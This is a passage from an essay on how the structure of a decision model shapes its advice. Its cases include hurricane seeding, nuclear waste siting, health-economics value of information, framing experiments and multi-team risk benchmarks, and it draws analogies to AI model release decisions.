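| Lowest probability of a beneficial effect at which the model still favors seeding | 3% | 41% |
| EVPI about the effect of seeding | $1 million | $14 million |

(The middle row keeps the probability of a harmful effect at 2%.) If only property counts, seeding is such a cheap gamble that further research is hardly worthwhile. If blame counts too, the government needs to be fairly confident that seeding works, and one more trial on a storm at sea would be worth about $3 million for a single later decision, more than ten times the cost of seeding. The case for further research thus depended largely on a judgment about blame, a framing choice that observing hurricanes could not have settled.

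### Objections at the time

In 1973 *Science* printed letters about the analysis from Bernard Power, Robert Kates and the hurricane modeler Hilding Sundqvist, with the analysts' replies. The statistician Frederick Mosteller reprinted the whole exchange in a book on statistics and public policy. In *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification*, Mosteller still considered the article and the letters "far cries from" the kind of cost-benefit analysis that could guide research funding. Such an analysis would have to cover losses in one region that offset gains in another, the cost of lawsuits, including international ones, and the chance that research would lead to improvements. Mosteller was partly objecting that the analysts had asked what to do about one approaching storm, which was a narrower question than the one he cared about.

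Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, raised the possibility that weaker hurricanes might encourage more building on the coast and leave total damage no lower, as flood protection had drawn more building onto flood plains. A model of a single storm cannot include this effect, because the buildings are already there when the storm arrives.

The project's scientists already knew of another possible problem. In September 1970 Stormfury's advisory panel reviewed computer simulations in which seeding lowered the strongest winds by about 10% but raised the total energy of the winds by about 20%. The panel warned that this could significantly increase the storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore, and cautioned against concluding that seeding does not make a storm "worse". The decision model measured a storm only by its maximum wind, which built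 in the assumption that a seeded hurricane does the same damage as a natural one with the same maximum wind.

### What unseeded storms revealed

NOAA and Stormfury's advisory panel attended a briefing on the decision analysis in January 1971. The government never seeded a hurricane that was about to strike the coast. Crews seeded one more storm, Ginger, in September 1971, but in its outer rain belt, far from the eyewall. According to Senesac, the project turned to observing hurricanes because suitable storms were too rare and proving the hypothesis would take several hundred experiments.

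Those observations undermined the hypothesis. NOAA's *30th Anniversary of Project STORMFURY evaluation article* summarizes a 1985 reassessment by four of the agency's scientists. Hurricanes turned out to contain plenty of natural ice and very little supercooled water, so silver iodide had little left to freeze. The most intense hurricanes also frequently replace their eyewalls naturally. An outer ring of cloud forms, the inner one decays and the strongest winds drop, which is what scientists had expected seeding to cause.

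The project's rules for choosing storms probably made this confusion worse, because they required a hurricane to be intense and have a well-formed eye, and intense hurricanes are the ones that often replace their eyewalls. Winds fell by 10 to 30% on four of the eight days when crews seeded a hurricane, and the scientists attributed the lack of response on the other four days to faulty seeding or badly chosen storms. Mosteller warned about this kind of selection in weather research generally. When investigators can choose among several analyses of their results, the usual measures of statistical confidence no longer apply, and Bayesian calculations have the same problem.

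The analysts had not assumed that seeding worked. They gave "no effect" a probability of 49% and recommended more experiments. But their advice relied heavily on the results from Hurricane Debbie. With the probabilities from before Debbie and the responsibility cost included, seeding would have come out more than $20 million worse than leaving the storm alone. Debbie raised the odds of "beneficial" against "no effect" from 1:5 to 1:1, because in the model the winds of an unseeded storm rarely fall as far as Debbie's did. The probability of a natural 30% drop in 12 hours is only about one in forty.

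With a standard deviation of 25% instead of 16% for natural changes in storms like Debbie, the evidence from Debbie would have raised the probability of a beneficial effect only to about a quarter. If the rest of the model is unchanged, this is below the 41% needed to justify seeding. An analyst could have found this weakness by varying the figure for natural change, without knowing anything about eyewall replacement. There was reason to try this because, according to the 1970 annual report, natural variations were sometimes as large as the expected effect.

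The same report shows how the physical explanation changed. The scientists first thought that freezing water would itself supply the heat needed to weaken the storm. By 1970 they had calculated that, over repeated seedings, it could supply only a tenth to a hundredth of what their computer model required. They then proposed that freezing made clouds grow, which released much more heat from condensing vapor. This explanation fitted Hurricane Debbie better, but the process still needed supercooled water to start.

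The decision model put a value on repeating the seeding, but learning more about unseeded hurricanes eventually settled the matter. Some officials regarded this kind of comparison as a luxury. Myron Tribus was an assistant secretary in the Commerce Department, which ran Stormfury jointly with the Navy. In *Physical View of Cloud Seeding*, he questioned whether experimenters should leave about half of their flights unseeded regardless of the expense, and called decision analysis "a more useful tool" than the classical statistical approach. A decision model can assign value to unseeded flights, but it gives them none if its author treats the range of natural changes as known rather than uncertain.

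Neyman (1979), a statistician who studied cloud seeding, described a sounder approach of finding the facts in an exploratory phase and then confirming that they hold generally. The seeding of Debbie belonged to the exploratory phase. The country lost little, if anything, when the government did not follow the model's advice, because seeding would probably not have weakened the storms.

### Adding storm shutters to the options

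*Does It Make Sense To Modify Tropical Cyclones?* (Klima, Morgan and colleagues, 2011) analyzed hurricane modification again, four decades after Hurricane Debbie. It considered a different technique and included strengthening buildings, an option the 1972 model did not have.

The technique uses wave-driven floating pumps to bring cold water up through tubes 300 meters long. Hurricanes draw their energy from warm water, so cooling the surface in front of one should weaken it. The researchers assumed the pumps would work and asked whether they would be worth the money. Placing pumps off Miami every season would cost $0.9–1.5 billion a year, and placing them in front of an approaching storm would cost $400–700 million each time. Fitting storm shutters to every unprotected home in Florida would cost $1.4–1.8 billion a year, with the price spread over 30 years.

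They then took a storm like Hurricane Andrew, which devastated part of south Florida in 1992, and placed it 48 hours from Miami. They varied its direction, forward speed and wind speed according to historical records to produce 27 versions, and ran each through a government damage model. Natural variation made more difference than any of the measures did. A modified storm had a 21% chance of turning back into the Atlantic, in which case every measure would cost more than doing nothing.

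Seasonal pumps had the lowest expected cost, but only by a small margin. Strengthening buildings by every available method reduced damage by nearly as much, and its net cost was less uncertain, so a cautious government might prefer it. The pumps' advantage also depended on officials deploying them. After a few false alarms, officials might hesitate and leave the city unprotected when a dangerous storm came. Shutters on all homes and commercial buildings became a better choice than pumps if the chance of such a failure exceeded 30%, and shutters on homes alone became better than pumps if it exceeded 60%.

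Adding shutters as an option also changed the decision being analyzed. Nobody can fit shutters to a whole state in 48 hours, so they are an alternative to the pumps only if the choice is made before hurricane season. A choice made that early has to account for ordinary storms as well as rare catastrophes, and strengthened buildings resist both. Klima and colleagues also observed that owners can decide about their own shutters according to how much risk they accept, whereas a single actor, probably the government, would decide whether to modify a hurricane. That actor might also face lawsuits, since a modified hurricane may no longer count as an act of God.

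The 2011 comparison counted only wind damage, because storm surge was a small part of the expected damage from this storm. In a few of the less likely versions, which came ashore just south of Miami, surge damage reached 80% of the wind damage. Follow-up work from the same research program, in Klima's doctoral thesis (2012), covered both hazards at five places on the Miami-Dade coast. Surge did more damage than wind in frequent storms but less in rare ones. A barrier, which had not been among the options in 2011, gave the best protection against surge. For wind, the best option was a combination of measures that included the pumps, provided the pumps worked and people deployed them correctly.

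### Five sites for nuclear waste

In the mid-1980s the US Department of Energy had to choose among places, whereas officials in the hurricane case had to decide whether to act. A 1982 law required the department to recommend three sites for detailed study as the country's first permanent repository for highly radioactive waste. It had nominated five: Yucca Mountain in Nevada, Richton Dome in Mississippi, Deaf Smith County in Texas, Davis Canyon in Utah, and Hanford in Washington State. Studying a site meant digging shafts for underground tests and could cost up to $1 billion (Merkhofer and Keeney, 1987, *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites*).

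The department compared the sites by multiattribute utility analysis, a way of combining several kinds of consequence into one score. Analysts list the consequences that matter, such as deaths among workers, damage to the landscape, cost, and radioactive releases thousands of years later. They estimate how each site would perform on every item and convert the estimates to a common scale. They then ask how much of one consequence the decision-maker would accept to avoid some of another, and derive weights from the answers. In the simplest version, a site's score is a weighted sum:

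U(site) = Σᵢ kᵢ · uᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the site's performance on consequence i, uᵢ converts this to the common scale, and kᵢ is the weight.

Yucca Mountain had the highest overall score, followed by Richton Dome, Deaf Smith County, Davis Canyon and Hanford. In May 1986 the department recommended Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith County and Hanford, which had ranked first, third and last.

DOE had already described the analysis as an aid to the decision in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Sites Nominated for Characterization* (1986), which says that no formal analysis can account for every important factor. The department's guidelines also called for a variety of rock types. Yucca Mountain is tuff, a rock formed from volcanic ash, and Hanford stands on basalt. The other three sites were in salt, and two of them were among the three highest scorers.

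This was a reasonable concern, and the analysis did not capture it because it scored sites one at a time, while the department had to choose a set. If salt turned out to have an unexpected defect, two salt sites might fail together, so the three highest-scoring sites are not necessarily the best set of three. But variety explains only the choice of Hanford. Richton Dome is also in salt and scored higher than Deaf Smith County, so choosing it instead would have given the same variety of rock types.

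The model's ranking also attracted criticism. All five sites scored well on containing the waste after closure, so they differed mostly in their scores for construction and operation. *Analysis of MUA Decision Methodology* rebuilt the scales for this earlier period and concluded that construction cost drove the department's ranking. For example, if two sites differ by $2 billion in cost and by ten expected deaths, the deaths count for as much as the cost only if the weights value each life at $200 million. Cost may well deserve to dominate when the sites are about equally safe, but someone reading a ranking of nuclear waste sites would probably assume it ranks them by safety.

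Value-of-information reasoning also casts doubt on the legal requirement to study three sites. Suppose each study costs $1 billion and each site has an 80% chance of proving suitable, independently of the others. Studying all three at once costs $3 billion, while studying them in turn and stopping at the first suitable site costs $1.24 billion on average. The second and third studies are usually worth nothing, because they cannot change the decision once the first site has passed. However, studying sites in turn takes longer if the first one fails, and it gives up the chance to pick the best of several suitable sites.

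Congress made the ranking irrelevant in 1987 by amending the law to direct the department to study only Yucca Mountain. The department applied for a license in 2008, but a new administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010, after years of opposition from Nevada. The 1986 scores covered social and economic effects on nearby communities but not the chance that a state would block the project. Including that chance might not have changed the ranking, since the other states did not want the waste either, but leaving it out made every option look more achievable than it was.

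Unlike the hurricane model, this one failed mainly because of how officials used it. The department needed to compare sets of three sites but commissioned a ranking of single sites. It then departed from that ranking even where its own reason for doing so did not apply. The analysis was still valuable because the scores were public, so anyone could see that the department had chosen the lowest-ranked site and ask why.

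### What medical research is worth

Health services decide about new treatments all the time, whereas hurricane seeding and waste disposal were single decisions. Health economics is probably the field where analysts use value-of-information calculations most regularly. These analysts express a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. They then give each QALY a monetary value and subtract the treatment's cost from the total.

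A hypothetical drug costs £10,000 per patient and adds 0.1 QALYs a year for as long as it works. The health service values a QALY at £30,000. Trials have followed patients for two years, and nobody knows whether the effect continues after that. If it stops at two years, the drug is worth £6,000 and the health service loses £4,000 on each patient. If it lasts ten years, the drug is worth £30,000 and the gain is £20,000. With a 30% chance that the effect lasts ten years and a 70% chance that it stops at two, the expected gain is £3,200 per patient, so the health service should pay for the drug.

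Suppose the health service could find out how long the effect lasts. Three times in ten it would use the drug and gain £20,000 per patient, and otherwise it would refuse and lose nothing. The average gain is £6,000, so the EVPI is £2,800 per patient. To set a research budget, analysts multiply the EVPI by the number of patients whose treatment could still change. With 5,000 new patients a year for ten years and a trial that takes four years, the result would arrive in time for 30,000 people, so the trial is worth at most £84 million. A funder can compare this ceiling with the trial's cost and with the ceilings for other research, and can calculate similar figures for single inputs to see which is most worth studying.

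The calculation also depends on whether the health service can reverse its decision:

| Policy | Expected gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no possibility of withdrawing | £160 million |
| Wait for the trial, then decide | £180 million |
| Adopt now, withdraw if the trial goes badly | £244 million |

The figures leave out the trial's cost and do not discount later benefits. Adopting the drug is better if the health service can withdraw it later. If it can't, perhaps because patients and doctors would not accept withdrawal, waiting is better even though the drug has a positive expected value today. An analyst who compared only "adopt" and "reject" would overlook the option to wait.

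In Britain, Karl Claxton and colleagues tested the approach with the public program that funds research on health technologies. Their 2004 pilot study found that analysts could produce such calculations within the program's short deadlines. However, a 2013 systematic review by Lotte Steuten and colleagues found a large academic literature but few examples of the calculations informing real funding decisions.

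The method has probably seen little real use for three reasons. The calculation needs a complete decision model of the disease and its treatments, which may not exist when a funder is choosing topics. For a long time it also took a great deal of computing. And funders usually choose among proposals that researchers send them, whereas the method is best at identifying questions that someone ought to study. We can infer little from this about whether the method's advice is good, and with so few real uses, there is not much of a record to judge it by.

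### Uncertainty about the model itself

Health economists have gone further than most analysts in studying uncertainty about a model's structure. In their review *Characterizing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Analytic Models* (2009), Laura Bojke and colleagues sorted structural uncertainties by whether they concerned the treatments to compare, the events to include, the statistical methods used for estimation, or unresolved clinical questions. Analysts usually dealt with these by scenario analysis, running the model under each assumption in turn and showing all the results.

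Scenario analysis shows uncertainty openly, but it can leave a decision-maker unable to choose. For the invented drug, it would report a loss of £4,000 under one assumption and a gain of £20,000 under the other, without showing how to weigh them. It also cannot estimate the value of finding out which assumption is right. The calculation above could do both because it turned the structural question of how long the effect lasts into a number with a probability attached. Bojke and colleagues discuss this approach, along with averaging the results of several models, weighted by how plausible each one is.

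Christopher Jackson, Linda Sharples and Simon Thompson averaged versions of a model of implantable defibrillators, devices that correct dangerous heart rhythms, weighting each version by how well it should predict new data. This works where the versions make different predictions about something researchers have measured. But two models can fit a two-year trial equally well and give completely different predictions for year ten. In a 2011 paper on structural uncertainty, Jackson, Bojke and colleagues recommend adding the disputed assumption to a larger model as a parameter and, where data are lacking, asking experts for its probable range. The results then depend on the experts' judgment, as the decision to seed depended on judgments about Debbie, but readers can see that judgment and vary it.

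Mark Strong and Jeremy Oakley studied the harder case, where modelers suspect their model is wrong but have no alternative to compare it with. Working with James Chilcott on a model of a program to promote exercise, they defined a model's discrepancy as the gap between the truth and what the model would predict if all its inputs were correct. This gap is hard to estimate for a whole model, so they split the model into its intermediate steps and judged how large the error could be at each one. They then calculated which errors contributed most to the uncertainty in the result, and therefore which parts to rebuild.

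In a later paper, *When Is a Model Good Enough?* (2014), Strong and Oakley used the same idea to calculate the expected value of model improvement, which is the expected gain from removing a model's structural error before deciding. The calculation has the same form as EVPI, with the error as the unknown quantity. When there are two options and the error in the difference between them follows a bell curve centered on zero, it reduces to a short formula:

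Value of removing the error = s · φ(m/s) − m · Φ(−m/s)

Here m is the better option's lead according to the model, and s is the standard deviation of the error in that lead. φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point.

In the drug example, the leading option is ahead by £3,200 per patient. If the modelers think their error has a standard deviation of £2,000, a perfect model would be worth only about £46 more per patient, because an error large enough to reverse the advice is unlikely. If the standard deviation is four times as large, at £8,000, a perfect model would be worth about £1,840 more per patient, or about forty times as much. A crude model can therefore be good enough when one option is far ahead, but a close decision may need more accuracy than even a detailed model provides.

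This method requires people to estimate only how large a mistake might be and at which step, whereas scenario analysis requires them to say what the mistake is. The reasoning behind hurricane seeding had several steps: silver iodide freezes water, the heat this releases makes clouds grow, the clouds form a new eyewall, and the winds fall. If the scientists had been asked in 1970 how wrong they might be about each step, they might well have expressed doubt about the supply of supercooled water, since they had already found it too small for their original theory. A large possible error at that step would have given measurements of water and ice inside hurricanes a high value.

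The result is only as reliable as the modelers' estimate of their own error. Modelers who are overconfident about a model will assign it a small discrepancy and then calculate that improving it is hardly worth the effort.

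## Experiments on how problem structure changes judgments

Modelers who estimate their own error need some sense of what they have left out. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people judge what is missing by giving different groups the same problem laid out in different ways. None of the experiments described here concerned AI or release decisions, so each application to a release model is an inference.

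### Causes removed from a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate risks such as the chance of a serious accident at a nuclear reactor. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a 1978 experiment that used a fault tree for a car that will not start. A group of 93 students saw a tree with six causes (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh category for all other problems. They estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each category. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six causes removed. Everyone was told in the instructions that the list of causes was probably incomplete.

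Students who noticed the gap should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". The last column shows how large that category would then have been, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Group | Causes removed | Share given to "other" | Share "other" should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 23% | 61% |
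| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

Most of the missing share went to the causes still listed. In the first group of students, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics raised "other" by about 40% of the amount needed, compared with 16% for the students who saw the same tree, although there were too few mechanics to be sure of the gap or its size. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust completely.

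In a follow-up experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also judged that the car was less likely to fail to start in the first place. Suppose a release model lists one misuse route, such as attacks on software, and adds a row for "other misuse". If experts respond as the students did, they will give a lower total risk than if the model listed five routes, even if they know about all five. Adding an "other" row is the usual way to admit that a list is incomplete, but in these experiments it made up for only a fraction of what was left out.

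The students may have reasonably assumed that whoever drew the diagram had included the main causes. The same assumption would be a problem in a release model, because experts who think the modeler has already considered everything important may not look for the omissions the modeler hopes they will catch.

Engineers also overlook causes when they design real systems. Slovic and colleagues collected examples, including the nuclear plant at Browns Ferry, Alabama, which had five emergency cooling systems for its reactor core. The cables that controlled them ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five. An analyst who multiplied five small failure probabilities together would have got a tiny number that left out the risk of a shared fire.

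### Wording and question format

The best-known framing experiment varied only whether the wording presented an outcome as a gain or a loss. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When the descriptions counted lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a gamble with the same expected result. When the descriptions counted deaths, only 22% preferred the certain option, now described as 400 people dying. A decision model offers some protection against this effect, because 200 survivors out of 600 and 400 deaths out of 600 are the same entry in its table, but it doesn't protect against a missing branch, which changes the entries.

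The form of a question can also change the numbers that go into a model. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment by Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor in which four groups judged how deadly various illnesses and accidents are. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people who have a heart attack die of it, and the average answer was about 13,000. Another estimated how many people survive for each one who dies, and those answers implied 131 deaths per 100,000. The true figure was 16,250. By analogy, a developer that asks experts how many serious attacks to expect per million downloads may get a very different risk estimate than if it asks how many harmless downloads there will be for each attack.

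### More categories, more probability

Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich found in 2003 that people's probability judgments shifted with the number of possibilities a question suggested. For example, "How likely is it that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, that Sunday is the hottest day or that it isn't. "How likely is it that the hottest day next week will be Sunday?" describes the same event but suggests seven. Answers to the first kind of question drifted toward one half, and answers to the second kind toward one seventh.

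Decision analysts often ask an expert to divide 100% among a set of categories. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) showed that this drift affects the probabilities experts give. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from an "ignorance prior", which gives every listed category the same probability, and then adjust too little for what they know. The drift was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

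The effect has held up fairly well, though it may be smaller than the early studies suggested. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 American participants, under a preregistered plan. Espinosa (2025), who handled the paper's review, reports in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* that most scenarios showed the effect. Seven of the estimated effects were smaller than the originals, one matched, and two were indistinguishable from zero.

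*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes the drift as a weighted average of what a person believes and an even split. In a simple version with n categories:

stated probability = w · belief + (1 − w) · 1/n

The weight w is 1 for someone who ignores the layout completely, and 0 for someone who just divides 100% evenly.

The invented developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should keep control if the probability of serious misuse uplift exceeds 7.1%. In this example, the expert it consults always believes the probability is 5% and is nearly immune to the drift, with w at 96%. If the question offers two categories, uplift and no uplift, the expert states 6.8% and the decision model recommends open weights. If the question lists five kinds of uplift alongside "no uplift", the expert's probabilities for the five add up to 8.1%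 and the decision model recommends controlled access. If the question lists five kinds of "no uplift" and only one of uplift, the expert's stated probability of uplift falls to about 5.5%.

Serious misuse is rare in most release models, and splitting probability evenly across the listed routes distorts estimates the most for rare events, because the result is so far from any sensible answer. Both short and long lists can bias the estimates, since experts may forget routes that a short list omits and overestimate routes on a long list that they would otherwise dismiss.

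The weighted average also suggests a way to correct the drift, which was the purpose of the paper on interior additivity. If every question is yes-or-no, the drift adds the same amount to each answer, so subtracting one answer from another removes that amount. Suppose an expert believes that three outcomes have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and that w is 80%. The expert states 66% when asked about the first outcome alone and 82% when asked whether either the first or the second will happen. The difference of 16 points is 80% of the expert's 20% belief in the second outcome. Similar subtractions give 56 for the first and 8 for the third, and scaling the three figures to total 100 recovers the original beliefs.

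This arithmetic works only if the drift is equally strong in every question. It also cannot help with an outcome nobody thought to ask about. A cruder check would be to ask two groups of experts the same question with different lists of outcomes and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Splitting an objective

The way an objective is divided can also affect how much weight people give it. In a multiattribute analysis like the one for the nuclear waste sites, people often set weights using a value tree, a diagram that divides each broad objective into measurable parts. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people trees with the same three objectives, divided into three, four, five or six parts in all. People gave significantly more weight to objectives that were shown in more detail.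 This happened with several ways of asking for weights, though the effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from people's judgments of whole options.

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, explain this much as Fox and Clemen explain the drift in probabilities. They suppose that people start by dividing the weight equally at each branching of the tree and then adjust too little. If so, the weights depend on how the tree is arranged as well as how detailed it is.

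Suppose a release model compares one harm, misuse, with four benefits of open weights, such as faster innovation and outside scrutiny. If the model lists all five items together and splits the weight equally, misuse starts with 20%. If it groups the four benefits under one heading, misuse starts with 50%. If it instead lists five kinds of misuse beside a single item called "benefits of openness", misuse starts with 83%. All three layouts cover the same considerations, and a reader might find each one natural.

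Jacobi and Hobbs built their model so that analysts could estimate the bias and correct for it, but two other studies cast doubt on whether one correction would suit everyone. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, reanalyzed earlier experiments and argued that averages over large groups do not describe what individuals do. Averages also tend toward even weights because opposite priorities cancel out. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports an experiment in which dividing an objective sometimes raised and sometimes lowered its weight, and could change which objective ranked highest.

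That experiment's explanation is that people's answers mostly express an order of importance and only partly express how much more one thing matters than another. Suppose someone gives misuse 100 points and benefits 50, which gives misuse two thirds of the weight. If the question then splits benefits into two kinds, a consistent person would give the two kinds a total of 50 points. A person who thinks mainly in ranks may give them 50 and 40, since they come second and third. Misuse then has only 53% of the weight, although the person still considers it the most important.

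These objections matter for release decisions because a handful of people at a company may set the weights. An adjustment that is right for the average of a hundred students could easily push one chief executive's weights the wrong way. It would probably be safer to show those people what their weights imply, such as how much added risk of an attack they would accept to speed up research by a year, and ask whether they agree.

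### Objectives that nobody mentions

Splitting changes the weight of an objective already in the model, but a missing objective has no weight at all. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested how often people leave out objectives they care about. Participants first wrote down all their objectives for a personal decision. They then saw a master list of about 30, ticked those that mattered to them, and marked the ones they had already written down in some form.

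| Participants and decision | Number of people | Relevant objectives | Listed unaided | Recognized only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students, choosing a business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Executive MBA students, the same choice | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| MBA students, choosing an internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The internship group was still making its decision and had a week to think about it, with a reminder halfway through, but it did no better than the others.

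Importance ratings and rankings suggest that people cared about the objectives they ticked but had not listed themselves. A week after making their lists, the executive students ranked their ten most important objectives, and 35% had failed to write down the one they ranked first. The internship group rated the objectives it had missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for those it had listed and only 2.9 for the chance to mentor other employees, which the researchers had added as a check. But Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the omissions led to worse choices, and two business schools might rank in the same order on seven objectives as on fourteen.

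The same paper describes a case closer to a release decision. In 1995 Keeney interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software, a company recently formed from about a dozen others, and asked what it should aim to achieve. Each interview took about an hour, and the executives could correct their lists afterwards. Together they produced 39 specific objectives, which the group agreed represented the company's aims. On average each executive had named 14 of them, and only one had named more than half. Although Keeney prompted them to consider customers, shareholders and society, among others, only one gave a specific objective about society.

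Executives who list their objectives for releasing an AI model might similarly leave some out. They would probably remember revenue and reputation, but they could easily forget the volunteers who maintain free software and would have to deal with many newly discovered flaws. This omission could change the recommendation.

*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) examined ways to improve how people generate objectives. In its largest experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship and then received one of six instructions.

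| Instruction | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.6 |
| People usually miss more than half; add any more | 2.8 |
| The same warning; add at least three | 3.1 |
| The same warning; add at least six | 3.9 |
| The same warning; add at least nine | 4.9 |
| The same warning, with four categories to consider | 3.6 |

When simply asked to check the list, four out of five people added no objectives. The warning produced most of the improvement, and a demanding target helped further. Providing categories was not reliably better than the warning alone. The added objectives were no less important to the students than the original ones.

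In another experiment, with 158 students, giving some of them four sample objectives did not help. After allowing for the samples, they listed no more objectives than students without help, and they later recognized 10.8 objectives they had missed, on average, compared with 7.9 for the unaided group. Bond and colleagues suggest that the samples fixed people's attention on similar ideas. If that is right, a team that opens a published release model before writing down its own objectives will tend to reproduce that model's list, including the gaps. The researchers recommend that each person make a list alone and try to double it before the group pools its lists, and that people look at a ready-made template only at the end.

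Even the better remedies leave out many relevant objectives. In a small study, 20 doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic considered about 22 objectives relevant. Their unaided lists covered an average of 9.6 of these, and going through a set of categories added 2.9, which still left out more than nine.

### Language models as the experts

One release model, which favors early access for defenders, uses a panel of language models in place of human experts. There is some reason to suspect that such a panel is open to the same effects. In 2024 Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked language models for the probabilities of related events and found that the answers often broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled human errors. Daniel Paleka and colleagues built automatic tests for language models that make forecasts, which check, for example, whether the probabilities of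 an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Neither study removed branches from a tree of causes or divided a category into parts, and the models they used are now several generations old, so they give a reason to test a panel but don't show how a current one would behave.

Such a test would be easier to run on a language model than on mechanics. A mechanic who has seen the full fault tree cannot forget it, so the 1978 experiment had to compare different people, and only 29 mechanics took part. A language model can answer the same question in separate conversations, hundreds of times with the full list of misuse routes and hundreds of times with a shortened list. A modeler could then measure how much of the omitted routes' probability is assigned to "other", and whether the shift is large enough to change which release option ranks first.

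Asking a language model to list the routes or objectives is riskier. Pooling worked at Seagate because the executives had run different companies and overlooked different things. Twelve copies of one language model would probably omit many of the same things, even if each were told to play a different expert.

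## What happens when several teams model the same risk

The experiments with fault trees and value trees varied the layout of a problem and measured how much people's answers changed. A more direct way to measure a modeler's influence is to give several professional teams the same system and compare their results. Because the system is fixed, any differences must come from the teams' data, methods or reading of the question.

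### The Ispra exercises

In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, began organizing such comparisons for nuclear safety. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) covers four of them, on system reliability, common cause failures, human reliability, and the sequences of events that lead to accidents. A common cause failure happens when one event disables several components at once, as the fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant did. Ten teams looked for such failures in the backup water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany, according to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987). *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) reports that fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the human reliability exercise.

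In an early exercise on system reliability, the error ranges that teams put around their own estimates were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams, according to *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002). This would make sense if each team varied the inputs to its model but kept its own reading of the problem, because its range would then leave out much of what another competent team would have done differently.

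Analysts can also misuse good failure data when they apply it to a system with a different number of backups. *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), one participant's report, warns of two such errors, both of which make the system look far more dangerous than it is.

### Seven analyses of one ammonia plant

Lauridsen and colleagues reported on a later comparison, the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams from six European countries analyzed the same plant, which stored toxic ammonia in a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes and in ten smaller pressurized tanks. Six teams estimated how often various accidents would happen. The seventh only counted how many independent failures each accident would require.

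The six teams' estimates differed by a factor of up to about 10,000. The coordinators then gave everyone the same pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest for five of the accidents.

| Accident | Spread at first | Spread with common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
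| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurized tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads ships | 1,400 | 620 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads trucks | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about how much equipment was in use and for how long, as with the 10-inch pipe. One team expected a rupture about once in 6,000 years and another about once in 50 million. The first assumed 900 meters of pipe in use all year, and the second assumed 100 meters in use for 20 hours a year. These differences in length and hours account for a factor of about 3,900. The teams' failure rates per meter of pipe, which came from general industrial data, differed only by a factor of two. When both teams had to assume ten meters of pipe in use for 8,000 hours a year, their estimates also differed only by a factor of two.

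Lauridsen and colleagues attribute such mismatches partly to flaws in the exercise, since the teams visited the plant only once and the scenarios were ambiguous. In a normal study, the plant's staff could have told the analysts how long the pipe was.

The disagreement about trucks had a different cause. One team divided the failure of the unloading arm into four possible causes, including a truck moving while still connected and a faulty connection. It found data for only one of the four and estimated the rest by judgment, and those estimates made up most of the total. Without this team, the spread would fall from 14,000 to 40. But this team may have been closer to the truth, even with rough guesses, if the others' figures left out trucks that drive off too soon.

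Lauridsen and colleagues could measure the effect of different inputs, but not how much of the overall spread came from model structure, because the models contained different sets of events and nobody could run two of them on identical inputs. They also rated the sources of uncertainty qualitatively, and judged the definition of the scenario most important, ahead of failure rates and the choice of physical model. For example, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed that the steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one assumed a hole in 40% of the roof.

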